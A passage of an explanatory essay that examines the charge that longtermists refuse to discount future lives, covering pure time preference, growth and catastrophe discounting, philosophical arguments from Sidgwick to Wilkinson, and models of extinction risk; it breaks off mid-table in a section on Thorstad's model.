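# The charge that longtermists refuse to discount the value of future lives

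## What the critics say and what longtermists have written

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better should rank among humanity's main moral priorities. Philosophers at Oxford, chiefly Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, developed it in the late 2010s out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Longtermism starts from how large the future may be. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, as Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, and descendants who settled around other stars could last a thousand times longer.

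Strong longtermism makes the further claim that the long-term future is the top priority in the most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend two forms of this view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, and Thornley's *Summary* of the paper distinguishes them. One form is a claim about which acts have the best results, and the other is a claim about what people ought to do.

Critics say that longtermists refuse to discount the future. According to these critics, longtermists give a person born in ten thousand years the same weight as a person alive today, and because there could be so many future people, their interests always outweigh those of the living. The charge is partly right, but "discount" has several meanings, and longtermists accept discounting in some of those senses.

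### What a discount rate does

A discount rate is the percentage by which the weight given to a future benefit or harm falls for each year of delay. The reduction compounds, so at 1% a year the weight halves about every 70 years. This has little effect over the term of a pension but an enormous one over the life of a civilisation. For people living 1,500 years from now, the calculation divides the value of their welfare by 1.01 multiplied by itself 1,500 times, or about 3.03 million. The welfare of a million such people would together weigh about a third as much as that of one person alive today. A planner who applied that rate to human welfare would have to let the million die to save one person now.

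Hardly anyone would defend that choice, yet governments and firms use rates well above 1% every day. They can do so with a clear conscience because they are mostly discounting money. The standard formula for the rate at which to discount future consumption descends from the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the underlying theory in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If η is 1, someone twice as rich gains half as much from an extra pound; if η is 2, a quarter as much. The product ηg is the growth term, which gives a future pound less weight because whoever has it will probably be richer. With growth of 2% and an η of 1, it is 2% a year. The other term, δ (delta), is pure time preference, which gives well-being itself less weight only because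 it comes later. Ord defines it in much the same way in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, but writes it as ρ.

Someone can therefore set δ at zero and still discount money at 2% a year. That combination is common, and much of the quarrel over longtermism comes from people who mistake a zero δ for a zero r.

There are two more reasons to give the future less weight, and the formula has no separate term for either. The first is that humanity may not survive to see it. If humanity runs some yearly risk of extinction, called the catastrophe rate, then a benefit due in 1,500 years should count only in proportion to the chance that anyone is there to enjoy it. Some economists include this rate in δ, which makes calculation easier but obscures the difference between risk and pure time preference. A 1% yearly risk shrinks the million people to almost the same fraction of a life as a 1% pure time preference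 does, but for an unrelated reason. A planner who discounts for risk gives the million full weight if they come to exist, and could raise their weight today by making the world safer. A planner with a 1% pure time preference would count them as a third of a life in total even if they were certain to exist.

The remaining reason is ignorance. People may have no adequate basis for judging whether an act's distant effects are good or bad on balance, which philosophers call cluelessness. A discount rate is poorly suited to this problem because it reduces the weight of effects already judged good or bad, and a clueless planner can't make that judgment. Greaves and MacAskill treat cluelessness as an objection separate from time preference.

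### The critics

Effective altruism was in the news again in the autumn of 2026. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a New Republic article of 12 October, traces the revival to a feud with the Trump administration that began when the Department of Defense posted a slogan in favour of "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". Gyauch-Lewis's own objection is that the philosophy gave Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding wealth. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), published on 18 September by the philosopher Émile Torres, a longtime critic of the movement, opens with its ties to the convicted crypto founder Sam Bankman-Fried and its purchase of a castle near Oxford. These criticisms concern the movement's conduct and influence, and could be entirely justified whatever the right value of δ.

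The technology executive Shyam Sankar comes closer to the moral premise. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, published in The Free Press on 14 September, Sankar (2026) describes a philosophy that ranks all needs by a common calculus and so gives no priority to one country or one species. He has its adherents ask why people should value "ourselves and our children more highly than the countless generations" to come. He objects to impartiality in general, including counting future people equally, and his objection does not involve a discount rate.

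A discount rate would not give the critic what he wants. He appeals to an agent-relative reason, meaning one that depends on who is acting, such as a parent's reason to favour their own child. Pure time preference does not depend on who is acting. It discounts a man's own grandchildren exactly as much as strangers born in the same year, and it gives a stranger alive today more weight than either.

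Three days later Josh Marshall took up the subject in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*. He calls the popular versions of effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism (an overlapping community devoted to improving human reasoning) a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas". He complains about how far ahead these people look, describing them as preoccupied with extinction centuries, millennia or even millions of years away. Marshall also makes a concession that other critics could usefully copy, that even if these ideas are absurd, it doesn't follow that AI is safe.

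Two of longtermism's sharper critics do not treat equal weight for future people as the whole of the doctrine. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs in July 2021, Torres argues that longtermism goes far beyond the thought that "we should care about future generations no less than present ones", and warns readers not to confuse it with that sensible view. Torres attacks the idea of humanity's "potential", which Torres takes to mean colonising space and creating a vast population of digital minds. Karpf's *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, also a hostile essay, lists the equal moral worth of future people as one step among several in the longtermist argument.

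Those who attack the discount rate itself are mostly people inside effective altruism, some of whom want more of the movement's money to go to global poverty. In one version of their argument, a time traveller can save either a child born in 1930 or that child's great-granddaughter, born in 2020. If every date has equal weight, the traveller should be indifferent. But the great-granddaughter will never be born unless the child survives, so the critics conclude that the earlier rescue must be worth more and that a positive discount rate should reflect this.

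The proposed rate comes from fertility. Suppose a woman has 2.4 children, of whom 1.2 are daughters, a generation of 25 years later, and suppose three quarters of her own life expectancy then remains. The rate r is the one that solves

1 = 1.2 / (1 + r)²⁵ + 0.75

which gives about 6.5% a year. The practical consequences are large. At that rate, a programme that saves a million people every year for a century beats one that saves five billion people a hundred years from now, by roughly 15 million lives to 9 million in present terms.

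Longtermists have a good answer to this. They claim that a fixed amount of well-being has the same value whenever someone experiences it, all else being equal, and in the time traveller's case all else is far from equal. If saving the child also brings about her descendants, then their lives count too, each at full weight, and the earlier rescue does more good without any discount. The 6.5% is an estimate of how fast the consequences of saving a life multiply, not of how much less a later life matters. Since fertility is falling in most of the world, it would be a poor guide even to the next hundred years.

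The same critics also argue that a zero rate makes the value of an endless future infinite and so makes every comparison impossible. A project that saves one life a year forever would tie with a project that saves 500 million a year for the first century and one a year after that. But anyone who compares running totals finds that the second project is about 50 billion lives ahead after a hundred years and stays ahead. Infinite totals do cause trouble in harder cases, but this case does not require a discount rate.

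### What longtermists accept and what they reject

Longtermist texts plainly reject pure time preference. Greaves and MacAskill assume a rate of zero. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) explain the reasoning for general readers in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. They agree that a pound now is better than a pound in ten years, because people will probably be richer by then and an extra pound does less for the rich, but they argue that joy and sadness do not lose value in this way. They imagine someone who can save either one person from torture in ten years or two people from torture in a hundred years, with no other consequences, and they think it clear that one should save the two.

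The example is useful because it is less extreme than it looks. The two rescues are 90 years apart, so any pure time preference above about 0.77% a year reverses the answer. At a rate of 1%, which sounds cautious, the planner should save the one. That verdict gives anyone who finds it repugnant a reason to reject even small values of δ. Readers who don't find it repugnant disagree with longtermists on this point, and the moral arguments over δ begin there.

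In an appendix to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, Ord considers each term of the discount rate separately. He rejects pure time preference. He accepts the growth term for money and whatever money readily buys, but denies that it applies to extinction. The term exists because an extra pound is worth less to the rich. Survival is not a gain of that kind, and richer descendants would, if anything, have more to lose from ruin. *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change*, a paper in the ethics of economics from outside longtermism, supports this limit by arguing that the assumptions behind growth discounting fail for the most important long-term costs of climate change.

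That leaves the catastrophe rate, which Ord accepts. *The discount rate is not zero* reports that he treats the rate as the sum of all natural and man-made risks, and one minus the rate as humanity's chance of getting through the year. Ord also insists that the rate must vary over time. Using a constant rate would mean assuming that humanity can never become safer, which is one of the main points in dispute.

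Ord's treatment of discounting, the best known by a longtermist, accepts two reasons for discounting, each within its proper range, and rejects a third. His position is not unusual. *The discount rate is not zero*, an essay written from within effective altruism, says that discounting for the chance that future people never exist is widely accepted there. It criticizes longtermists for seldom doing this in practice, since they often describe a vast possible future but rarely estimate its expected size.

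This criticism has some merit, though the chapter by Greaves and colleagues is a counterexample. They suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion people in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, which would mean 100 quadrillion people. Multiplying by the 0.1% chance reduces the expected number to 100 trillion, still more than 10,000 times the number alive today.

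### Equal weight and possible people

One premise is that lives count equally whenever they are lived. Longtermists who put preventing extinction first usually also rely on the premise that it is a loss when possible people never come to exist.

If δ, the rate of pure time preference, is zero, then a leak of buried waste that poisons people in 2500 is as bad as the same poisoning today. But a zero δ doesn't settle how to count a virus that makes everyone sterile, so that nobody is alive in 2500. Nobody would be suffering that year, and whether the missing lives are a loss is a question in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. A zero δ counts the missing lives in full if they are a loss, but otherwise there is nothing to discount.

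Whether to discount future lives and whether to count possible lives as gains are separate questions. On a person-affecting view, morality is about "making lives good but not about making good lives", as Greaves and colleagues put it. Someone who holds this view can give future suffering full weight and still think extinction is no great tragedy, apart from its effects on those who live through it. Someone else could count every possible life as a gain and discount it at 3% a year. Ord (2020) covers the topics in separate appendices, finishing with discounting before he argues in *Appendix B* against the person-affecting view and for preventing extinction.

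Sankar's sentence merges the two objections. He sets "our children" against the "countless generations that come after us", as though all of them were going to exist and the only question were how to rank them. Some readers will recoil because they think a distant person's pain matters less, and others because they don't think people who may never exist have any claim. Only the first group is objecting to a refusal to discount. Torres's objection to "potential" is much closer to the second group's.

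Greaves and colleagues concede that the case for reducing extinction risk "hangs on our moral view". They fall back on the argument that other lasting changes, such as who controls advanced AI or how much the climate warms, would make life better or worse for people who will exist in any case. This argument depends heavily on giving future lives equal weight, and much less on the value of creating new people.

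### Three readings of the charge

The broadest version of the charge is that longtermists apply no discount at all. This is false of what they have written, since Ord accepts discounting money for economic growth and discounting the future for the risk of catastrophe. It could still be true of their practice if they cite the size of the future without considering the odds, or claim to know effects that nobody can foresee.

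A narrower version of the charge is that longtermists do not discount the value of future lives merely because they come later. This is correct, and Greaves and MacAskill state it as a premise. Whether it is a mistake remains open.

The version of the charge with the most at stake is that refusing to discount is what makes the future outweigh the present. Greaves and colleagues use a figure of ten billion people a century, or 100 million a year, which allows a rough check. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, all future people together weigh at most as much as ten billion present ones, even if humanity is certain to survive for ever. The 100 trillion future people then count for not much more than today's population. The same chapter discusses a $20 billion asteroid defence that would cut the risk of extinction this century by one in two million, at a cost of $400 for each future life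 saved. With the 1% rate, the cost rises to at least $4 million. Ord himself writes that comparisons of long-term effects are usually "extremely sensitive" to the pure rate.

However, strong longtermism does not need δ to be exactly zero. It could survive a rate of 0.01% a year, at which the same ceiling is a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the present population. Both ceilings also assume that humanity is certain to survive and that every life that never happens is a loss. Without those assumptions, the future can lose most of its weight even if δ is zero.

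## Moral arguments over whether a life counts less for being later

Philosophers were arguing about pure time preference long before anyone spoke of longtermism. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick (1907) asked how far people should consider posterity when its interests seem to conflict with their own. He answered that, from a universal point of view, when someone lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness. His one qualification was that a person's effects on later generations, and even the existence of those generations, are less certain. His zero rate of pure time preference therefore left room for discounting for risk.

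In his 1928 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save, and for most of the paper he set δ at zero. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. A reply to the forum post *On Frank Ramsey, the first explicit longtermist* points out that the economist Arthur Pigou had blamed a defective "telescopic faculty" eight years earlier. Ramsey may not have believed his own remark. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek quote another piece in which he says that he pictures the world in perspective, in time as well as space, and that the eventual death of everything has a present value of "almost nothing".

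Neither Sidgwick nor Ramsey offered much of an argument against time preference. Sidgwick's universal point of view excludes it almost by definition, and the weak imagination Ramsey blamed might explain why people discount without showing that they are wrong to.

### Parfit's method

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a fuller argument in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, following a short version in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (Parfit 1981). In §121 of the book, someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a century later it wounds a child. Parfit thinks it is no excuse that the child did not yet exist when the glass was left. He compares time with space. Someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and hits a stranger cannot plead that the stranger was far away, and Parfit thinks distance in time is no better an excuse.

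In Appendix F, Parfit takes the reasons economists give for discounting one at a time and asks whether each depends on lateness itself or only on something that tends to accompany it.

Predictions about the far future are more often wrong, which is a good reason to give them less weight. But the discount should then depend on the chance of error, which does not grow by a fixed percentage every year. An equally doubtful prediction about next week should be discounted just as much.

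Opportunity cost is another common reason for discounting the future. Someone who receives a pound now can invest it and have more than a pound later. In *Energy policy and the further future*, Parfit (1983) limits this argument to things that can be reinvested. Health cannot be, and a child killed by leaking radiation in 2200 loses as much as a child killed by it today.

The growth term already allows for the prospect that later people will be richer, and Parfit objects that a discount by date would also penalise anyone who is poor in a wealthy century. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the wealthy of that century should be the ones to help, since today's billionaires can help today's poor at far less cost to themselves than the Victorians could have. This is a sensible view about who should pay, but it does not make the help worth less to the person who gets it.

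Some economists argue instead from democracy, saying that governments should discount because voters do. Tyler Cowen and Parfit responded in a 1992 essay, *Against the Social Discount Rate*. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, they argued that the policy harms future generations, who are not among the voters.

In the same essay, Cowen and Parfit ask readers to imagine learning at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, an adviser in Cleopatra's day would have counted one death then as equal to more than 700 million deaths now.

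The comparison with space has become the standard short argument for a zero rate, and Ord repeats it in *The Precipice*. It works against anyone who thinks distance matters in itself. Nobody proposes a discount per kilometre, and even a rate of 0.1% would make a person in Sydney count for about one 24-millionth as much as a Londoner. But time differs from space in ways that could matter morally, most obviously because people can affect what comes after them and not what came before. Parfit's method is similarly limited, because showing that each proposed reason concerns something other than lateness doesn't rule out that someone will find a better one.

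Cowen devised an argument against discounting well-being by date, which Greaves (2017) presents in *Discounting for Public Policy* using the example of Sarah, who could live either in this century or in the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. Under the Pareto principle, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one, so Sarah's living later is better. A positive discount rate on well-being (δ) can favour the earlier life. At 1% a year, a life that began a century later would have to be about 2.7 times as good to count for more. Anyone who discounts well-being by date must therefore sometimes prefer an outcome that is worse for Sarah and better for nobody.

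### Would a zero rate demand extreme saving?

Many economists accept that impartiality is attractive but reject a zero discount rate because of what it seems to require. Investment makes later people richer by more than it costs the people who invest. If later people count equally and there are enough of them, the present generation should apparently live very frugally for their benefit.

A simple growth model shows how large the effect is. Suppose that capital always earns a return r and that all income comes from capital. A society that saves a share s of its income then grows at a rate of s times r. According to the Ramsey formula, saving is at its best level when r = δ + ηg, so the best growth rate is g = (r − δ)/η. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

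s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

With a return of 5%, the best saving rates are as follows.

| η | δ = 0 | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% |

The top left figure matches the economist Kenneth Arrow's calculation that, without pure time preference, people should save at least two thirds of their income. Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the present generation. Greaves adds that the complaint has more force against saving for later generations than against giving to the poor today, because those who save are poorer than those who benefit.

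But the table also shows that raising δ is a weak remedy. With η at 2, a pure rate of 1% lowers saving only from 50% to 40%, while cutting the weight of people a century away to 37%. With δ at zero, raising η from 2 to 4 halves the saving rate. Several economists whom Greaves cites prefer this solution. It also fits the complaint better, because if the trouble is that the poor are giving to the rich, the remedy should depend on who is rich. A high η gives extra weight to a later generation that turns out poorer than the present one, whereas a positive δ reduces that generation's weight however poor it is.

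If η is as high as 4, taking a pound from someone twice as rich as the recipient does good overall even if nearly fifteen sixteenths of it is lost on the way. Anyone who chooses that figure to avoid heavy saving should therefore also accept very heavy redistribution among people alive now. The model leaves out technical progress that happens without saving, and Greaves notes that assuming more of it tends to lower the best saving rate.

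Parfit argued that people who object to extreme sacrifice should say so directly. They could hold that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount. That limit would cap the total sacrifice, but it would give no reason to prevent a small disaster in 100 years rather than a much larger one in 200 with the same money.

### Sums that never settle

The technical case for a positive δ comes from futures that never end, whose undiscounted totals can be infinite. Comparing running totals still ranks some of these futures, as it did the critics' two life-saving projects, but not all of them. Suppose one future gives successive generations 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, while another gives them 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. The future with the higher running total then switches with every generation, forever. Any constant positive δ removes the problem, as long as there is a ceiling on each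 generation's well-being, because the terms shrink fast enough to make the sum finite.

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans listed conditions that a ranking of endless futures might reasonably meet, including that adding the same first period to two futures should not change their order. He proved that any ranking that meets his conditions must show impatience, at least sometimes ranking a future higher when the better of two periods comes first. In 1965 another economist, Peter Diamond, proved that no complete ranking can treat generations equally, count every gain to a generation as an improvement, and be continuous, which roughly means that very small changes in a future never cause a jump in its rank.

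A simplified case shows how the conflict arises. In one future, only the first generation gets a benefit. In the next, only the second generation gets it, and so on. Equal treatment means that all these futures are equally good. But each generation gets nothing in any future after the one in which it benefits, so the sequence approaches, generation by generation, a future in which nobody benefits. If continuity applies to this kind of sequence, that future must be as good as the first one, even though it is worse for the first generation and better for nobody.

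The theorem shows that these conditions conflict, but not which one to drop. Continuity is the obvious candidate. In this example, it requires treating a benefit that moves ever later as though it were fading away, which nobody who gives generations equal weight has any reason to accept. Greaves reports that Lars-Gunnar Svensson later found complete rankings that treat generations equally and meet the other conditions once he changed the continuity requirement.

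The result would be of little use to critics even if everyone accepted continuity. The economist Partha Dasgupta observed that any positive rate of pure time preference, δ, is enough, and Greaves gives the example of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year. That rate would not change any decision about the next billion years. A constant yearly risk of extinction also makes the expected total finite, even without pure time preference.

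### Our children before their grandchildren

Andreas Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, gives the fullest defence of discounting based on special relationships, the last item on Parfit's list. People may care more about their own children than about strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower moral status. The next generation consists of their children and the one after that of their grandchildren, and the tie weakens at each step. So people may give each generation somewhat less weight than the one before, which Mogensen calls discounting for kinship.

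One of Parfit's two objections was that special relationships make no difference when someone inflicts a grave harm, so kinship could not justify discounting the victims of buried waste, for example. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, because most people think it much worse to divert a runaway trolley onto one's own child than onto a stranger, even to save five others. He adds that large policies change who is later born, so the distant people they affect would not otherwise have existed, and it is unclear whether the policies harm them at all. The trolley reply is the better of the two, but it shows only that harming one's child is worse than harming a stranger, not that harming a stranger matters less than Parfit thought.

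Parfit also objected that kinship could not support a constant discount rate. He argued that kinship adds to the concern we owe everyone, and that this basic concern remains after the extra concern has faded, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen agrees and accepts a falling rate instead. Under a falling rate, a society may make plans that its successors will predictably want to reverse, which some philosophers regard as irrational. Mogensen replies that successive generations are different people with different children, so a conflict between their plans does not make any one person inconsistent.

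Mogensen calculates that a constant rate of 1.5% a year would reduce the weight of people 500 years from now to 1/1,710. Someone who used that rate would have to value one member of their own circle above 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500. At 1.5% a year, it would reach that floor in a little over 400 years, and δ would have to be zero from then on.

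Kinship also gives people no reason to favour earlier strangers over later ones. A Norwegian choosing between helping poor Bangladeshis now and helping poor Bangladeshis in 2150, for example, is probably not closely related to either group. Mogensen responds by considering what humanity should do together. He imagines two mothers who can jointly rescue two of three drowning people. Each has a reason to save her own child and is indifferent between the other two, yet together they have most reason to save both children. In the same way, all living people together may have reason to favour the next generation, which contains all their children. This argument could suit a climate treaty, but it is less useful to a single donor choosing among strangers, the kind of decision longtermists most often discuss.

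Mogensen does not claim that his view avoids the demands of the far future. If each of the 100 trillion expected people in the estimate by Greaves and her colleagues has a weight of 1/500, together they still count as much as 200 billion people, about 25 times the number now alive.

### Two missiles

Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends a bolder view he calls Robust Temporalism, which holds that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. In his main example, a woman who will spend her life in a military bunker can stop only one of two missiles. One would destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other would destroy a town of 6,000 in seventy years. Many people tell Lloyd that she should save the 5,000.

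A constant discount rate of about 0.26% a year is enough to make the two towns equal, which is less than the case first seems to require. But over about 8,000 years, even that rate would rank one life today above a billion lives then. Lloyd rejects any such result and concludes that the weight given to future lives must level off above zero, because people have a general duty to save anyone, which nearness can add to but not replace.

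Lloyd explains why nearness should matter in terms of what people can affect. Each person at each moment has a "region of moral concern", the part of space and time they could still influence. The woman in the bunker and the residents of the first town face almost the same future events, while the residents of the second town will arrive too late to affect the next seventy years. Lloyd suggests that sharing this burden creates a special obligation, much as friendship does.

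This also gives Lloyd an answer to the comparison with space. If the woman could save either of two people at the same future moment, one nearby and one in Australia, each of their regions would lie wholly inside hers, and those regions would be the same size. The overlap therefore depends on distance in time but not on distance in space, so he has a principled way to treat the two differently.

It is less clear whether the overlap matters morally. Lloyd admits that he does not know how to measure it if the future has no end, and the problem is serious even if the future does end. If it lasts a billion years, a delay of seventy years would remove only a tiny part of what the woman and the second town share. The account also gives no extra protection to beings who are not moral agents, such as animals. The intuition about the missiles may be sounder than the theory Lloyd uses to support it.

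Neither defence supports a constant yearly discount rate, as both philosophers say. Each defence sets a minimum weight for distant people, so its threat to longtermism depends on how low that minimum is. For 100 trillion expected future people to count no more in total than the eight billion now alive, the minimum would have to be about 1/12,500 of a present person's weight. A critic would then have to value one present person as much as about 12,500 people in the far future and, by Mogensen's test, as much as the same number of living strangers.

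### The price of rejecting longtermism outright

Some critics think that longtermism would be false even if the future were certain to be vast and people had good ways to improve it. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, examines what these critics would have to believe. He defines In-Principle Longtermism as the claim that, in at least one possible case, a chance of 1 in 1,000 or less of improving the far future is better than a certain benefit to everyone alive. In his cases, the choice determines which future people exist, so none of them can complain that the other option would have been better for them.

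He begins with a case that involves no risk. In the first outcome, a present person has a great life and two future people have okay lives. In the second, the present person has an okay life and two different future people have great lives. A third outcome has the same people as the first, but the present person and one of the future people have great lives, and the other future person has an okay life. If it makes no difference who has which life, the third outcome is exactly as good as the second. The third is also better than the first, because one person gains and nobody loses. So the second outcome is better than the first.

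To deny this in every such case, whatever the numbers of people, a critic must reject at least one of three principles:

- Anonymity: it does not matter which people have which levels of well-being.
- Same-Person Pareto: if the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for some and worse for none, it is better.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.

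Many critics would willingly drop Anonymity, but Wilkinson shows that the conflict remains even if they replace Anonymity with the weaker principle that any two outcomes with equal numbers of people are comparable. Critics must also deny that an outcome is better whenever it has more total well-being, a higher average and less inequality. This last denial is the easiest to accept, since some established theories already include it.

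A critic who accepts the verdict in cases without risk can still reject In-Principle Longtermism when risk is involved, but only by giving up transitivity or accepting what Wilkinson calls Timidity, the view that at some point no gain, however large, is worth a tiny reduction in the chance of success. A critic who keeps transitivity must also either accept a version of Timidity for individual lives or deny that a gamble is better when it is a better prospect for every person affected.

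A final result, which does not rely on the riskless verdict, is that the critic must reject Anonymity or one of three other principles. The first is that events a choice cannot affect, such as how many people lived in ancient Egypt, should not change the ranking of the options. The second is that one option is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. The third is that in a world with one inhabitant, the better outcome is the one that is better for that person. Most of these results also apply to preventing extinction if adding an extremely happy person never makes an outcome worse.

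Wilkinson's results are about which outcomes are better. Lloyd could accept all of these results and still say that the woman in the bunker has a stronger duty to the nearer town, because his claim is about duty.

A critic who relies on δ has to accept one of the drawbacks Wilkinson identifies, since Sarah's case shows that pure time preference conflicts with Same-Person Pareto. Even then, the critic's rejection of longtermism depends on the facts. At 1% a year, and with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, helping someone 1,500 years from now counts about a three-billionth as much as giving the same help to someone today. Helping some 24 quintillion such people would therefore still count as much as helping everyone now alive. Nobody expects so many people, but the critic's rejection depends on that prediction being right.

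## Models of survival odds and of effects nobody can foresee

The expected number of future people depends mostly on how long humanity lasts. In the simplest model, the catastrophe rate, h, is the same every year. The chance of reaching year t is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Adding up these chances over all future years gives an expected future of 1/h years. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 means a thousand years on average, and a risk of 1 in a million means a million years.

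The case of the million people showed that weighting lives by survival odds gives nearly the same figures as a pure time preference at the same yearly rate. The two methods differ when groups living at the same date have different odds of surviving until then. Suppose that in the year 5000 some people will live on Earth and others in a colony that is more likely to last that long. A planner who weights by survival odds gives the colonists more weight, while a planner with a pure time preference treats the groups alike. Estimates of survival odds also change with new evidence. If astronomers learned that a dangerous comet would miss, the first planner would give more weight to everyone due to live after it passed, while the second would keep the same weights. Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, compare the risk of calamity to the risk that a borrower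 defaults, which leads a lender to value a loan less without thinking that money matters less next year.

Ord accepts this kind of weighting, so the dispute is over how large h is and whether it will stay the same.

### An expected future of 8,200 years

The 2022 forum essay that criticised longtermists for rarely estimating the expected size of the future also offers an estimate. Its author argues that the risk to human survival will never fall to zero, because old dangers linger, new technology creates more, and dangerous tools keep getting cheaper. The author thinks this century is unlikely to be more than ten times as risky as normal, which suggests a long-run risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. At that rate, humanity could expect 10,000 more years, but higher risk over the next two centuries lowers the figure to 8,200. A population of 11 billion people living 88 years each implies about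 125 million births a year, or 1,025 billion future people in total.

The text cites Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk this century, but a footnote shows that the calculation uses 1 in 1,087 a year, or about 1 in 10 a century. The author sets the long-run rate at roughly a tenth of the present one. Using Ord's estimate would therefore make the long-run rate about 1 in 5,500 a year, and the same method would give only about 4,300 years.

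The author also divides 8,200 years by a lifespan of 88 to get 93, the number of further people who will exist for each life saved now if every generation exactly replaces itself. Dividing 1,025 billion future people by 11 billion living ones also gives 93. This challenges longtermist priorities, because preventing extinction and preventing one death from malaria would then deserve the same multiplier. Longtermists who count descendants only in the case of extinction would be favouring their own cause.

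One reader objected to the essay's figure of 93 because people tend to have more children after a disaster until numbers recover, so a death might prevent two future lives at most. Falling fertility makes that recovery less certain than it once looked, but the figure holds only if there is no recovery at all for 8,000 years. The objection doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to make up the loss.

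### Why a chance of safety dominates the average

Shulman (2022) gave the most damaging reply, in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*. He thinks humanity is more likely than not to reach a lasting state with very little risk of extinction. He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to stop engineered diseases, space settlements to limit the damage from any local disaster, and advanced AI to enforce treaties and block dangerous AI systems. When another reader asked how much risk would remain, he suggested about one in a million per century.

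At that rate humanity would last 100 million years on average, so even a 1 in 12,000 chance of reaching it would double the essay's estimate of 8,200 years. That estimate holds only if lasting safety is almost certainly impossible.

Shulman based his reply on a result the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1998. Weitzman argued that someone unsure which discount rate is right should average the weights the rates produce, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose there are equal odds that humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk forever or no risk at all.

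| Years from now | Survival if the risk is 0.1% | Survival given equal odds | Constant yearly risk giving the same survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 95% | 0.049% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 68% | 0.038% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 50% | 0.007% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 50% | 0.0007% |

In this example, humanity has about a 50% chance of lasting 10,000 years, because in half the cases there is no danger. Averaging the two rates to get 0.05% would put that chance below 1%. As time passes, the dangerous case contributes less and less to the average, until anyone still alive is almost certainly living in the safe one. Brody and Hughston prove more generally that, for any finite set of constant rates, the effective rate approaches the lowest.

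Economists have argued over whether Weitzman's result holds for interest rates. In 2004 Christian Gollier pointed out that ranking projects by their expected value at the end, instead of their expected value today, makes the effective rate climb towards the highest possible rate. Greaves writes in *Discounting for climate change* that most participants in the debate now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion but disagree about why. The dispute doesn't affect Shulman's argument, because he is averaging chances of survival, and when the level of risk is unknown, the overall chance of survival is that average.

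The same reasoning explains why Greaves and her colleagues, who allow a 0.1% chance of a billion years, expect about a hundred times as many future people as the forum author does. At a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is practically zero. The expected length of the future can change a good deal even if nobody expects complete safety. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of the philosopher David Thorstad, considers the economist Nicholas Stern's extinction risk of 0.1% a year alongside Yew-Kwang Ng's view that the figure is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the expected future is 5,500 years, the same as at a constant risk of 0.018% a year.

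Shulman's arithmetic is correct, but his argument offers no way to measure the chance of lasting safety, and his "more likely than not" is a personal judgement. The argument also includes little about what the safe state would be like. A world policed well enough to avoid extinction for 100 million years might also keep a cruel government in power for that long.

### Whether the danger will pass

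Many longtermists believe that extinction risk is very high now and that reducing it is enormously valuable. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that these beliefs are hard to reconcile. He begins by assuming a constant risk r in each century and a constant value v for each century humanity survives. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth f times v, however high r is.

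Suppose the risk is 20% a century and someone halves it for this century only. The chance of survival rises by 10 percentage points, and survival secures five centuries of human life on average, counting this one, so the gain is half a century. If the risk is 2%, halving it adds only one percentage point, but survival secures fifty centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life. Thorstad notes that a project that cut the risk by a trillionth might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

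Reducing the risk is worth much more if the danger is temporary. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries like the present one, if the risk stays at 20% a century during the dangerous period and then falls.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
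| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

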